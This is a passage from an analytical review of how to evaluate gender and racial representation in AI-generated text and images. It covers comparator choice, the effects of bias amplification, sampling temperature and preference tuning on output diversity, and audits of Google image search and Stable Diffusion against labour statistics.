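which is simply its share of the population. The job doesn't appear in the formula, so the target for American nurses is the same as the target for American chief executives. UN estimates, censuses and national surveys supply the numbers.

Giving every *category* an equal share would need a different defence. With eight categories, an equal split would assign 12.5% of American characters to Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders, who are about 0.2% of residents. The result would also depend on how officials draw up the list. If a census office split one of the eight groups in two, its members' share of the characters would rise from one-eighth to two-ninths, though nothing about them had changed.

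### Why occupational shares need their own defence

The prompt names a job as well as a place, so occupational shares might seem at least as relevant as population shares. Zheng and colleagues agree that they are relevant as a description, but object to making them the default standard. Who now holds a job depends on schooling, recruitment, promotion and, in some cases, discrimination. An evaluator who adopts the current composition as a target commits the system to reproducing it, whatever its causes. Even an accurate labour survey doesn't show that fiction should match it, because a story can portray engineers' daily work accurately without matching the profession's sex ratio.

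Zheng and colleagues place the burden of proof on evaluators who use occupational shares. These evaluators need a purpose that requires matching the workforce, and they have to defend that purpose separately. The paper doesn't say that using occupational shares endorses discrimination, or that such shares are never suitable. Appealing to fidelity to the facts, as a defender of the reflection claim might, doesn't remove the burden. Population shares and the composition of the Fortune 500 are also facts, so evaluators still have to explain why they prefer one fact to another.

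### How much the choice changes the verdict

To measure how much depends on the choice, Zheng and colleagues built a benchmark, AP-Bench. Six models wrote stories and character sketches about doctors, nurses, engineers, teachers, chief executives and cleaners in 12 places. With two kinds of prompt and 30 repetitions of every combination, each model produced 8,640 outputs, for a total of 51,840. One kind of prompt didn't mention demographic traits, and the other required the model to state the character's gender, race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation, without suggesting any answer. The main results come from the second kind, because models seldom mentioned race, religion or orientation unless they had to. These results therefore show what models choose when required to specify these traits, which may differ from what they write by default.

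The benchmark measures distance with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For outputs with shares *q* and a comparator with shares *p*, let *m* be the average of the two. The distance is then

½ Σ *q* log₂(*q*/*m*) + ½ Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*m*),

summed over the categories. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. A model whose American chief executives were all women would score about 0.31 against the resident population and 0.46 against the BLS share.

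The six models' distances from population shares, averaged over race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation, ranged from 0.508 to 0.606. Sampling noise can't explain distances this large, because the average would almost never have exceeded 0.033 if the models had drawn their characters at random from the population.

Zheng and colleagues then kept every output the same and replaced the population shares with equal shares for each category. The distance for a typical combination of trait, place, job and format changed by 0.279 to 0.355, depending on the model. With each combination weighted as in the main score, between 12.8% and 40.0% of verdicts changed across tolerances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass.

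Those percentages should be read with some caution because the tolerances are only diagnostic settings, and the equal split is a rather extreme alternative for traits such as religion, where some categories contain very few people. The percentages also don't cover gender. With two categories that are each close to half the population, switching comparators would change very little.

The swap also leaves out occupational shares, which the reflection claim usually relies on. In a smaller check, Zheng and colleagues took American stories from prompts that didn't mention gender and compared the characters' gender with 2025 BLS figures for the six jobs as well as with the population. A set of stories in which every nurse is a woman is closer to the occupational share than to the population share, while a set in which every engineer is a woman is closer to the population share. Switching from the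 population share to the occupational share changed the distance for a single job by 0.139 to 0.166 on average. Across all six jobs the changes partly cancelled out, and every model was slightly further from the occupational shares, by 0.030 to 0.061. The overall averages therefore make the choice look much less important than it is.

None of these distances measures unfairness on its own. Zheng and colleagues say that two further premises are needed: that unfairness is distance from the best-justified target, and that their population figures are close enough to that target. They leave the second premise open because they examined only two candidate populations and two ways of weighting people.

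### Whether residents are the right public

The premise that residents are the relevant population deserves the same scrutiny that Zheng and colleagues give to occupational shares. They present it as an assumption that others may overturn, and accept that the words "in the United States" don't imply it. The relevant population might instead be citizens, speakers of a language, the intended audience or the system's users. An American publisher commissioning stories for readers in Lagos could reasonably care more about those readers than about residents of the country named in the prompt.

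Zheng and colleagues' case for treating place and job differently also has a weakness. Borders, wars and immigration laws determine who lives in a country, and some of that history is as unjust as anything in the labour market. They concede this and reply that a resident belongs to the society a story portrays without first having to obtain the job. That seems right, but it supports their target only if the purpose is to give members of a society a fair chance of appearing in its fiction. The argument therefore depends mostly on the choice of purpose, and it gives someone who rejects that purpose no reason to prefer residents as the population to match.

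Residents also include children and retired people, who are not plausible chief executives. This hardly matters for sex, but it could matter for religion or race, where age groups often differ. One could instead use working-age adults or people with the necessary qualifications, but using qualified people moves the target back towards the labour market and its history. Zheng and colleagues say only that a target based on qualified or potential holders of a job would need its own defence. Some of their figures for sexual orientation already cover adults, while many of their census figures cover everybody.

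The hardest cases are jobs held almost entirely by one group. Women made up 97% of speech and language pathologists in the BLS figures that Danks and London cite. A target that ignores the job would make half of all fictional speech pathologists men. Some readers would find this unobjectionable, because a novelist may make any speech pathologist a man and nobody would call it a mistake. Others would feel that a thousand stories with that split misrepresented the profession. Both reactions are reasonable, and which one a reader has depends on whether they take fiction as evidence about the world. Some jobs, such as Catholic priest, have rules about who can hold them. Those rules determine some of the character's traits, so a target that ignored the job would be absurd. AP-Bench contains no such jobs.

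So residents are a defensible but not neutral choice for the prompts that Zheng and colleagues studied. They say that equal weighting of persons isn't a neutral fallback, and their argument about the burden of proof doesn't depend on it. An evaluator who prefers citizens, working-age adults or current employees faces the same four decisions.

### Tasks that call for occupational shares

For some tasks, occupational shares are the right target. A hospital that wants a thousand simulated nurses to test a new shift system needs them to resemble the nurses it employs. If men and women differ in how often they work part-time, a simulation with staff drawn from the general population would give the wrong result. A researcher who uses a language model to produce synthetic survey respondents from a particular profession likewise needs them to resemble the people in that profession. Zheng and colleagues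 give workforce simulation as a case where reproducing the observed composition can be an openly declared purpose.

Historical reconstruction is the other case they name. A museum that asks for a picture of a typical American boardroom in 1955 wants to show who sat in it. A picture that matched today's population would hide the exclusion that visitors may have come to learn about. The right distribution to match is the one from 1955, even though it was unjust, because the purpose is to record it.

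In both cases, knowing the purpose also settles most of what a search for "CEO" leaves open. The hospital's payroll determines the country, the year and the job category, and the museum's caption determines the period. An illustrator should use the figure of under 5% to depict the heads of the Fortune 500 in 2015, but not to depict American chief executives generally. The third premise can therefore be true of a particular task, but it is much harder to defend for a general-purpose search engine or image generator, because the operator rarely knows what the user wants the pictures for.

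Operators might choose a purpose only after seeing the results. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't stop an evaluator from redescribing the use to suit the result. A company whose generator draws only male pilots could claim that it had always meant to simulate the workforce. One test would be whether the company had pursued that aim elsewhere, for instance by checking its images of nurses and cleaners against labour statistics and updating the results as the statistics changed. If it first mentioned those statistics in response to a complaint, it probably wasn't trying to match the workforce.

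### Stories about talking animals

Some outputs, such as stories about talking bears, have no real population whose gender ratio they could match. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) chose animal stories for *Neutrality Bites* partly because the character's gender is therefore open and writers are known to fall back on human stereotypes.

Researchers gave six language models the start of a story in which an animal says, "I must go to the river", and arrives there. They varied the animal (bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit), the destination and the randomness of the model's output. They then used software to identify which pronouns in the 23,800 resulting stories referred to the animal. The models used "it" or just repeated the animal's name in 57.2% of stories, masculine pronouns in 40.6% (9,673 stories) and feminine pronouns in 2.2% (513 stories).

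Whether that is too few feminine characters depends on what we compare it with. The Pudding (2025), a data journalism outlet that had previously worked with Walsh on children's books, asked more than 1,300 people to finish nearly the same story. To hide their interest in gender, the organisers told respondents that they were repeating a 1980s study of people's predictive tendencies. In the version given to people, the animal always went to the river, so the fairest comparison uses only the models' river stories.

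| Who finished the story | "It", "they" or no pronoun | Masculine | Feminine | Feminine share of gendered characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, all destinations | 57.2% | 40.6% | 2.2% | 5% |
| Six models, river only | 65.6% | 31.6% | 2.8% | 8% |
| People, river only | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |

Finkley and colleagues report that, across all destinations, models were six times less likely than people to produce a feminine character. In the river stories alone, the ratio is closer to five, and the models also produced fewer masculine characters than people did. Feminine characters were still nearly absent, so the main finding holds. But someone defending the models could cite only the masculine figures to argue that the models were less male-centred than people.

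Animal genders in published children's books differ from those in the survey. According to UW News, of the 13 most common animals in 300 popular children's books, most were usually male, and frogs and wolves were male more than 90% of the time. Cats, ducks and birds were slightly more often female. Survey respondents were more likely to make every animal male, so a model that made most of its cats female would match the books but not the survey. The respondents weren't a representative sample of the public, because The Pudding recruited them from its own readers and through social media and email, with a chance to win merchandise.

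Each of these distributions records what people imagine or publish. A company could say that its model reflects them, but not that it reflects how many bears are female, and there are no facts about society for it to appeal to. Finkley and colleagues use the survey for comparison and don't want models to reproduce the respondents' three masculine characters for every feminine one. They recommend a more equal spread of genders, with room for characters of no stated gender, arguing that stories affect whom children see represented.

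## Why accurate training data need not produce matching outputs

Suppose an operator has chosen a population share to match and the training data record it perfectly. The second and third premises of the reflection claim then hold. The first, that the outputs match the sources, can still be false, because a program can learn a share exactly and not reproduce it in its outputs.

Suppose a job is 70% male, and a program has to guess each worker's sex from the job title alone. If it always guesses "man", it is right 70% of the time, but its output contains no women. Guessing "man" at random for 70% of workers and "woman" for the rest would match the workforce but lower the program's accuracy to 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%.

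If 70% of workers are men, a program that guesses "man" for a share *q* of them is right 0.7*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*) = 0.3 + 0.4*q* of the time. This rises with *q*, so the program is most accurate when it always guesses "man". An engineer who optimizes only for accuracy therefore gets the modal output, meaning the most common category every time. Even if only 51% of the workers were men, the most accurate rule would never guess "woman".

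### Counting errors and scoring probabilities

A loss function that simply counts errors rewards the modal output. Log loss works differently. The program states a probability for each possible answer, and its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true one. If it puts the probability of "man" at *q*, its average loss in the 70% job is

−0.7 ln *q* − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*),

which is lowest when *q* = 0.7. The loss there is 0.61, compared with 0.69 at *q* = 0.5 and 1.39 at *q* = 0.99. Overconfidence is expensive because three workers in ten are women, and the last program gave "woman" a probability of only 1%.

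Developers first train language models to predict the next word in a text, using log loss. This pushes a model's probabilities towards the proportions in its data, so the first premise is roughly right about this stage. But users see a story or a picture, and somebody has to choose the rule for producing it from the model's probabilities.

The same is true of risk scores. In the earlier invented example, the two groups' average scores differed by 20 percentage points, as did their re-arrest rates. Turning those accurate scores into labels at a threshold of 0.5 widened the gap to 50 points.

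### Amplification in image labelling

Amplification occurs when outputs are more skewed than their training data or some other comparator. The term goes back to *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017), in which Zhao, Wang and colleagues trained a program to label what was happening in photographs and who was doing it. Men made up 33% of the people cooking in the training photographs but 16% of those the program labelled as cooking in new ones. To measure amplification, the researchers took the more common sex for each activity and subtracted its share in the training data from its share in the program's labels. The average difference was 5 percentage points, and 7.2 points for activities in which one sex already had a share above 70%.

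A photograph contains evidence that a job title alone doesn't, but when that evidence is weak, a classifier relies more on the base rate. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) shows this for simple bell-shaped data. If 75% of cases belong to one class and the evidence barely separates the two, the most accurate possible classifier picks the larger class almost every time, and correcting this skew makes it less accurate. The paper also identifies amplification that doesn't improve accuracy. With too few examples, a standard training method gives too much weight to weak clues, and removing some of them reduced the skew without reducing accuracy. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) found in controlled experiments that amplification varied with a model's accuracy, capacity and overconfidence and with the amount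 of training data. It appeared mainly when group membership was easier to recognise than the category the model had to predict.

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found faults in the 2017 measure. It treated an object as male-associated if men appeared in more than half of its pictures, but one of the photograph collections had about 2.5 times as many men as women. Men appeared in 56% of the pictures with ovens, so ovens counted as male-associated, even though men were rarer in those pictures than in the collection as a whole. The measure also combined errors in labelling objects with errors in labelling people's gender. Men's share of the keyboard pictures rose from 70% in the data to 83% in the program's labels, even though the program reported too few keyboards in pictures of men. The increase seems to have come from labelling too many people near keyboards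 as men.

Their replacement measures amplification separately in each direction. Amplification from group to task is P(*T̂* | *A*) − P(*T* | *A*), and from task to group it is P(*Â* | *T*) − P(*A* | *T*), where *A* is the group, *T* is the task, and a hat marks the program's prediction. The sign flips when the group and task occur together less often than chance would predict. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) applies this definition to automated scoring of English learners' work, and *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) adapts it to image captions.

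One of Wang and Russakovsky's results bears on the first premise. The 2017 program had labelled the person as a man in 75.6% of images, although the true figure was 71.2%. When they moved the cut-off for "man" until the overall rate was right, amplification on the original measure fell from 0.040 to 0.001. Zhao and colleagues' remedy, which keeps the ratio of men to women for each label close to the training ratio, had reduced it only to 0.021. Most of the amplification in this case therefore came from a threshold that could be changed without retraining the program.

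Whether outputs count as amplified also depends on what they are compared with. Wang and Russakovsky tested FitBERT, a program that fills in blanks in sentences, on pronouns for various occupations. The same outputs had a task-to-group score of 0.137 relative to an equal split between "he" and "she", 0.037 relative to English Wikipedia, which was part of the underlying model's training data, and −0.125 relative to US labour statistics. The labour score is an average, so increases for some occupations cancel decreases for others, which hides a general lean towards "he".

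For COMPAS, they found almost no amplification at nearly every threshold but large differences in false-positive rates, and they warned against treating a lack of amplification as fairness. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) reports that a simple regression model trained on COMPAS data widened the gap between racial groups. The ratio between the groups' rates, where 1 would mean equality, was 0.48 in the data and 0.37 in the predictions. The two studies used different models and measures, so both results may be right.

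### Prompts that differ from captions

An image generator is trained to fit its data and has no correct label to guess, so labelling errors don't explain why it would amplify imbalances in that data. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared Stable Diffusion's pictures for 62 occupations with training pictures whose captions named the same occupations, measuring how far each set was from an even split between men and women. On average, the generated pictures were 12.57 percentage points further from an even split than the training pictures.

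Much of this difference came from the way people write captions. People tend to mention a worker's sex when it is unexpected. For example, 68% of the captions for female mechanics mentioned it, compared with 30% for male mechanics. The researchers' prompts named only the job, not the worker's sex. Women appeared in 25% of the training pictures of engineers but in only 10% of those whose captions didn't mention sex, and the generated engineers were also 10% female.

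The researchers then compared the generated pictures only with training pictures whose captions resembled the prompts and didn't mention sex, and amplification fell to 4.35 points. When they used the training captions themselves as prompts, it fell to 0.68 points overall and 2.05 points for captions that didn't mention sex.

This is probably the best evidence for the first premise, because the generator's outputs matched its training data quite closely once the comparison was fair. But it also shows that the reference class problem arises within the training data. The share of women among pictured engineers differs between captions that mention sex and captions that don't, and a short prompt resembles the captions that don't, which are more skewed. A generator that accurately reproduces its data can therefore show 10% women when 25% of the engineers in its training pictures are women. Small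 changes in a prompt's wording can also change the proportion. Stable Diffusion produced mostly men for "a portrait photo of an attorney" and mostly women for "a photo of an attorney at work".

### Sampling temperature

A language model usually writes by drawing each word at random according to its probabilities. Operators can adjust these probabilities with a setting called temperature (*T*). The program raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1, so a temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged.

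Temperature can change the split between men and women in a model's outputs without any change to the model or its training data. Suppose that a single word determines a character's sex, and that the model has learned a split of 70% men and 30% women. At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares both numbers, and men's share becomes 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%. At 0.2 it is almost 99%, and it approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. A temperature of 2 lowers it to about 60%.

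In practice, outputs follow the temperature formula less closely, because a character's sex can depend on many words. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) tested several sampling settings on OLMo, an open language model. They hardly changed how often the untuned model wrote about women in each job, but the lowest temperature tested was 0.7, at which the formula would raise 70% to only 77%. The settings had a larger effect on tuned versions of the model.

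### Tuning to people's preferences

After a language model has learned from text, developers usually tune it. They may first train it on example answers, then ask people which of two answers they prefer and train the model to produce answers that would earn a high reward based on those preferences. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), learning from examples penalises a model for leaving out anything common in them, much as log loss does, whereas maximising reward allows it to concentrate on one kind of answer.

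To keep the model from changing too much, developers add a penalty for drifting from the original. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best result a model can achieve has a simple form, which *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives:

new probability ∝ original probability × exp(reward / β).

With two options, tuning therefore multiplies the odds of one over the other by exp(reward gap / β). Suppose that before tuning, a model makes 70% of its engineers men, and that stories about men earn a reward higher by β. Tuning raises the odds from 2.33 to 6.34, and men's share becomes about 86%. If a model instead starts by making 33% of its chief executives women, as in the 2025 BLS figures, and the gap is 2β in women's favour, their share becomes about 78%. These examples are only illustrations, as nobody measured such rewards. The 78% is close to the lowest share of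 women that Zheng and colleagues found in their test of chief executives, but this doesn't show that tuning produced their figures.

Tuning can preserve a model's original proportions if the rewards are equal, but that requires raters to be almost exactly indifferent. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that the best tuned model multiplies each option's original probability by *p*^(1/β), where *p* is the share of people who prefer it. Suppose a model writes about male and female engineers equally often, 60% of raters prefer the stories about men, and β is 0.1. The odds that a story is about a man become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so men's share rises to 98%. That matches neither the 50% in the training data nor the 60% of raters who prefer stories about men.

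The penalty keeps every option's probability above zero, and *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes that it therefore prevents this sort of collapse. But an option's probability can still fall to 2%. GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse* that under common settings, such as a weak penalty, the objective specifies a concentrated distribution. On this account, a tuned model that returns nearly the same answer every time may be correctly optimizing the objective its developers chose.

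### What tuning has done to open models

Researchers can check such predictions on Olmo 3, an open model family, because the Allen Institute for AI released the model as it stood after each stage of training. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) drew 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. Two fully tuned versions kept only 38% and 34% of the original model's diversity. The stage at which the loss occurred depended on the tuning data. One version learned from the answers of two other models and lost most of its diversity at that stage, while a version with more varied examples lost more when developers tuned it to preferences. Versions that skipped both stages and went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93%.

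The tuned models' stories varied much less than the original model's, but a model acting as judge rated them higher in more than 97% of comparisons. Developers can miss this loss of variety because, as *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) explains, measures that grade one output at a time can't detect a fault that exists only in the distribution. Likewise, if a model's pictures of engineers all show men, a developer who checks them one by one will find nothing wrong with any of them.

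In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) tracked the balance of the sexes, which is distinct from diversity of meaning, across training stages in the same model family. They asked the models for short accounts of workers in 15 jobs without specifying the workers' sex. After the first tuning stage, the odds that a worker was a woman were 2.31 times those in the original model. They rose to 2.77 times the original odds after the second stage and 3.14 times after the third. An odds ratio of 3.14 would raise a one-third share of women to 61%.

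The examples in the first tuning stage don't explain this shift. Female words were only 7.7% more common in them than male ones, and most mentions of the 15 jobs referred to men. Some of the change might come from the prompts, because the original model continued a first-person text while the tuned ones followed an instruction. Tuning also left the stereotypes in place, and the models still portrayed carpenters as women far less often than secretaries.

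Thaler and colleagues found a similar pattern in the older OLMo model. The untuned version closely followed the proportions in its training text, with slightly fewer women, and tuning raised women's share. In *Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses* (2025), tuned models recommended jobs to men and women more evenly than untuned ones did. But more women overall doesn't mean more variety within a job, and modal outputs can exaggerate a job's real majority or reverse it. In *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025), van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues asked four commercial models for profiles of American workers. Two of the models gave every worker in the typical occupation the same sex. Across all four, the majority sex in the profiles was the minority sex in the real job about 16% of the time.

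Training doesn't have to narrow a model's outputs. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models' outputs are more varied than the texts they should resemble, and that further training on examples can bring variety closer to that of the texts, whether it starts too high or too low. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) finds that current tuning makes models worse at matching distributions, and presents a method designed for this task that makes them better at it than untuned models. GX-Chen and colleagues also kept more variety by changing the training objective.

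In each of these cases, engineers got a closer match or more variety because they trained for it. Even perfect data doesn't produce a match by default, because outputs also depend on what the loss function and the raters reward, the sampling settings and the user's wording. A match requires something like log loss, a temperature of 1, prompts that resemble the training data and rewards that favour neither group. A company whose outputs match its data has therefore made a design choice, even if all it did was leave the temperature at 1.

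## How closely real systems match occupational statistics

Systems don't match the workforce by default, so researchers audit them by giving them a list of job titles, counting the men and women in the outputs and comparing the counts with a labour survey. Audits published since 2015 have found a few close matches and many large gaps. Some systems show too few women and others too many, and Google's image search has done both at once.

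### How an audit works

An auditor chooses some jobs, finds the matching category for each in the occupational statistics, collects outputs, labels the sex or race of the people in them and compares the shares with the official figures. Each step can distort the result. Kay and colleagues followed these steps in their study of Google's image search, and later auditors have reused much of their method.

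Many job titles work poorly as image searches. Kay and colleagues left out "tailor" because women in the trade are called "seamstress". They dropped "dishwasher" because Google returned pictures of machines, "baker" because it returned people named Baker, and "hairdresser" because too many pictures also showed the client. That left 45 jobs. *Gender and Jobs in Online Image Searches* (Lam, Wojcik and colleagues, 2018), a study for the Pew Research Center, started with 239 titles and kept 105. Most of the pictures for "physical therapist", for instance, showed people receiving care.

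Such filters tend to remove jobs in which workers appear beside clients, patients or pupils, and women hold many of those jobs. Kay and colleagues compared the distribution of women's shares in the 45 jobs they studied with that in all 535 BLS occupations and found no significant difference. However, a test on 45 jobs could easily miss a modest difference.

An audit can report gaps that don't exist when job titles don't line up with statistical categories. The BLS has a single category for musicians and singers, and women made up 37.7% of it in 2017. Lam and colleagues searched for the two words separately and compared both results with that figure. Women were 29% of the musicians and 62% of the singers in Google's results, so the audit recorded too few women in one job and too many in the other. The gap for singers is the largest excess of women in the study, but it may not be real, because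 the share of singers who are women can't be worked out from the combined figure.

Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, ran into the same problem with "cleaner". The BLS separates janitors and building cleaners, about 29% of whom are women, from maids and housekeeping cleaners, about 89% of whom are women. Gupta and Brown merged them into a weighted average of 46%. Women made up between 8% and 20% of the cleaners depicted by the image generators they tested. That is 26 to 38 percentage points below the merged figure, 9 to 21 below the figure for janitors, and 69 to 81 below the figure for housekeepers. The generators underrepresent women by all three measures, but the size of the gap depends mostly on how the auditor defines "cleaner".

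Outputs also depend on how and when an auditor collects them. Search results change with the date, the searcher's location and the filters. A generator's pictures change with the wording of the prompt, so Gupta and Brown used five neutral phrasings, such as "a photo of a" and "a headshot of a", and made 20 pictures with each. The number of outputs matters too. If a system shows a woman with probability *p*, an auditor who draws *n* independent outputs will, about 95% of the time, find a share within

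1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

of the true one. When *p* is 0.5, this margin is 10 percentage points for 100 pictures, 22 points for 20 and 49 points for four.

The margin affects Gupta and Brown's finding that newer generators are more sensitive to wording. They base this on the standard deviation of men's share across the five phrasings, which rose from 9.6 points in the oldest model to 13.3 in the newest. But with 20 pictures per phrasing, chance alone could produce a standard deviation of about 11 points for an evenly split job and 7 points for one split 90 to 10, so it may account for much of the apparent sensitivity.

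Labelling introduces its own errors. A photograph doesn't reveal how a person identifies, so auditors record perceived gender, nearly always as male or female because the BLS uses only those two categories. Kay and colleagues had three online workers label every image and used the majority label. They dropped "firefighter" because so many of its pictures were dark silhouettes. They also did not ask whether the person in a picture had the job, because a labeller who thinks of construction workers as men might answer no for every woman.

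Many later auditors use software to label faces by gender, and its errors make lopsided jobs look more balanced than they are. In a job that is almost entirely male, nearly every error is a man labelled as a woman, and the reverse is true in a job that is almost entirely female.

Auditors of language models can avoid this problem by having the model state each person's sex and race, but the model's categories still have to match the official ones. The BLS counts Hispanic workers under a race as well, whereas the models that van der Linden and colleagues tested gave almost everybody a single label. Suppose the BLS counts 80% of the workers in a job as white, and a quarter of those are also Hispanic. A model that described this workforce perfectly, but labelled the Hispanic workers only as Hispanic, would label 60% of the workforce as white. An audit would then report a 20-point shortfall of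 white workers, caused entirely by the difference in labelling.

### Google's image results

Kay and colleagues collected the top 100 images for each job in July 2013. They wanted to know whether Google under-represented one sex across all jobs, and whether it exaggerated the imbalance that each job already had. They fitted two curves to the data. One was

logit(share in images) = *a* + *b* × logit(share in workforce),

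where logit(*p*) is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). If *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, the images match the workforce exactly. The other curve uses the workforce share itself on the right-hand side instead of its logit. This gives an S shape, in which mostly male jobs look even more male and mostly female jobs even more female.

The S-shaped curve fitted better, but the test that compared the two gave p = 0.06, just short of the usual standard of 0.05. The evidence for exaggeration was therefore weak. The evidence that Google showed too few women overall was stronger. For a job that is 50% women, the paper puts women's expected share of the images at about 45%, with a 95% confidence interval from 38.9% to 48.2%. (The fitted odds of 0.77 women to each man work out at 43.5%.)

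Apart from these tendencies, the images followed the BLS shares fairly closely. In mostly male jobs the two tendencies added up, so women made up a smaller share of the images than of the workforce. In mostly female jobs they roughly cancelled out, and women's share of the images was close to their share of the workforce. The claim that Google only reflected society was therefore more accurate for mostly female jobs than for jobs like CEO.

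Lam and colleagues repeated the exercise in the summer of 2018 with 105 jobs and more than 10,000 images. Women were 40% of the people pictured and 46% of the workers in those jobs. Google underrepresented women in 57% of the jobs and overrepresented them in 42%. Those percentages include trivial gaps, such as the one for stock clerks, where women were 38.2% of the people pictured and 37.9% of the workers. But only 16% of the jobs came within five points of the BLS share.

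The overall gap of six points makes Google look more accurate than it was. The average gap for a single job, ignoring direction, is about 12.5 points, calculated from the study's full list. Women were 71% of bill collectors but 20% of those pictured, and 2% of mechanics but 24% of those pictured. For "chief executive", the real share was 28%, but only 10% of those pictured were women. Kay and colleagues had found almost the same gap for "CEO" five years earlier.

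The 2018 results seem to understate gender imbalances rather than exaggerate them. Google overrepresented women in all 21 jobs that were more than 80% male and underrepresented them in all 19 jobs that were at least 80% female. Lam and colleagues took this as a sign that the images were more diverse than the workforce, citing plumbers, machinists and truck drivers as examples.

Labelling errors could explain much of this pattern. The Pew software was 95% accurate on its test photographs but only 88% accurate on a sample of faces from Google's results. The published error rates imply that it mistook about 10% of men for women and roughly 17% of women for men. If *w* is the true share of women in the pictures, the software would then report

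0.83*w* + 0.10(1 − *w*).

Women are 6% of truck drivers. If Google's pictures had matched that share exactly, the software would have reported 14% to 15% women, and it reported 15%. For plumbers, who are 2% women, it would have reported 12% for an exact match, and it reported 9%. For secretaries, who are 95% women, it would have reported 79%, and it reported 74%. Google's pictures may therefore have matched the share of women in these jobs more closely than the study suggests.

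The error rates are averages and may vary between jobs, but they are far too small to explain the results for mechanics or bill collectors. They also make the result for chief executives look worse, since the software would have reported about 10% women even if the pictures had shown none.

Lam and colleagues also found that the first woman appeared lower down the page than the first man, at position 3.7 on average compared with 2.0. Most of this gap seems to result from the shares of women and men in the pictures. If women are a fraction *w* of the pictures and the order is random, the first woman appears at position 1/*w* on average. Across the 105 jobs, this comes to about 3.3, so Google's ordering placed the first woman only slightly lower than a random order would have.

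Haley Swenson of the think tank New America, quoted in a Valley News report on the audit, was troubled by errors in both directions. She said pictures with too few women in a job may discourage girls from entering it, while too many female mechanics could lead people to underestimate how segregated the labour market is.

### One query fixed, another not

Google later said it had corrected the under-representation of women in its results. Feng and Shah tested this claim in a 2022 study described by the University of Washington. They searched for ten jobs on Google, China's Baidu, South Korea's Naver and Russia's Yandex, and examined the top 200 images for each. On Google, the share of women in the results for "CEO" now matched occupational statistics, but it fell when they searched for "CEO United States".

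If the search engine matched the workforce in general, the longer query should have fitted the BLS share better than "CEO" alone, because it names the country whose statistics the researchers used. Instead, it fitted less well. Shah had suspected that Google fixed the problem only on the surface, one query at a time. If so, the match for "CEO" came from a decision to adjust that search, and it would be poor evidence that the engine reflects society when left alone. But the researchers couldn't see inside the engine, and the extra words might simply have brought up different web pages. The other three engines had no such history with "CEO", but their results also shifted when the team added a term.

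Feng and Shah proposed three ways of reordering image results. The first shuffles the images at random, the second also takes account of each image's relevance score, and the third uses labour statistics to make the top images follow the real share. All three reduced large gaps, such as the one for "CEO United States", but only the third reduced the smaller gap for "truck driver United States". The engine therefore needed workforce figures as an input to match a workforce reliably.

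### What searchers prefer

User preferences may lead a search engine that learns from them to depart from occupational statistics. Kay and colleagues tested this by building pages of eight images with different proportions of men and women, including all men, all women, an equal split and the proportion in BLS data. Participants chose one image to illustrate the job in a hypothetical business presentation, then rated the page from 1 to 5.

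People tended to choose an image of whichever sex was more common in the job, even after the researchers adjusted for how professional, attractive or competent the person looked. The odds of choosing an image were roughly twice as high when the pictured person's sex made up 90% of workers in the job as when it made up 10%. Participants also rated whole pages higher when they showed more men for mostly male jobs or more women for mostly female ones, but they had no general preference for either sex.

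In the statistical model behind this finding, ratings for a mostly male job rise steadily with men's share of the page, so a page of eight men, the modal output, would get the highest rating. But the model allows only a steady rise or fall, so it couldn't have detected a preference for pages that matched the real share. The experiment does show that people judge results partly by whether they fit the stereotype. An engine that promotes the images people click on could therefore move away from equal representation without anyone at the company intending it. It could also move away from the BLS share, though the experiment doesn't establish that.

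### Image generators

Gupta and Brown tested four successive versions of Stable Diffusion on 20 jobs. Ten of the jobs were historically male and ten historically female, so a generator that matched BLS figures would have made about half of the people women. Labelling software classified 24% of the 8,000 pictures as showing women. One of the researchers checked 50 of the labels by eye and agreed with 48, so mislabelling is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

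The generators overrepresented men almost regardless of who does the job, rather than simply enlarging each job's majority. They exaggerated most male majorities. Men are 78% of computer programmers in the BLS figures but were between 97% and 100% of those in the pictures, depending on the version. Men were also 58% of the people pictured in the ten jobs that women historically hold. In one version, 22% of social workers were women, compared with 82% in the workforce, and in another, 31% of hair stylists were women, compared with 92%.

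Newer versions of Stable Diffusion did not steadily get closer to workforce statistics. They underrepresented women by an average of 27 percentage points in version 1.5, 28 in version 2.1, 31 in the widely used SDXL and 20 in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium did much better on teachers and social workers, but it underrepresented women among pilots. Women are 9% of pilots but made up only 2% of the pilots it generated, whereas the earlier versions generated 12% to 20%.

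A generator can produce gaps like these even if it follows its training data closely, because the data itself may not match the workforce. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar found that Stable Diffusion followed its training data fairly closely.

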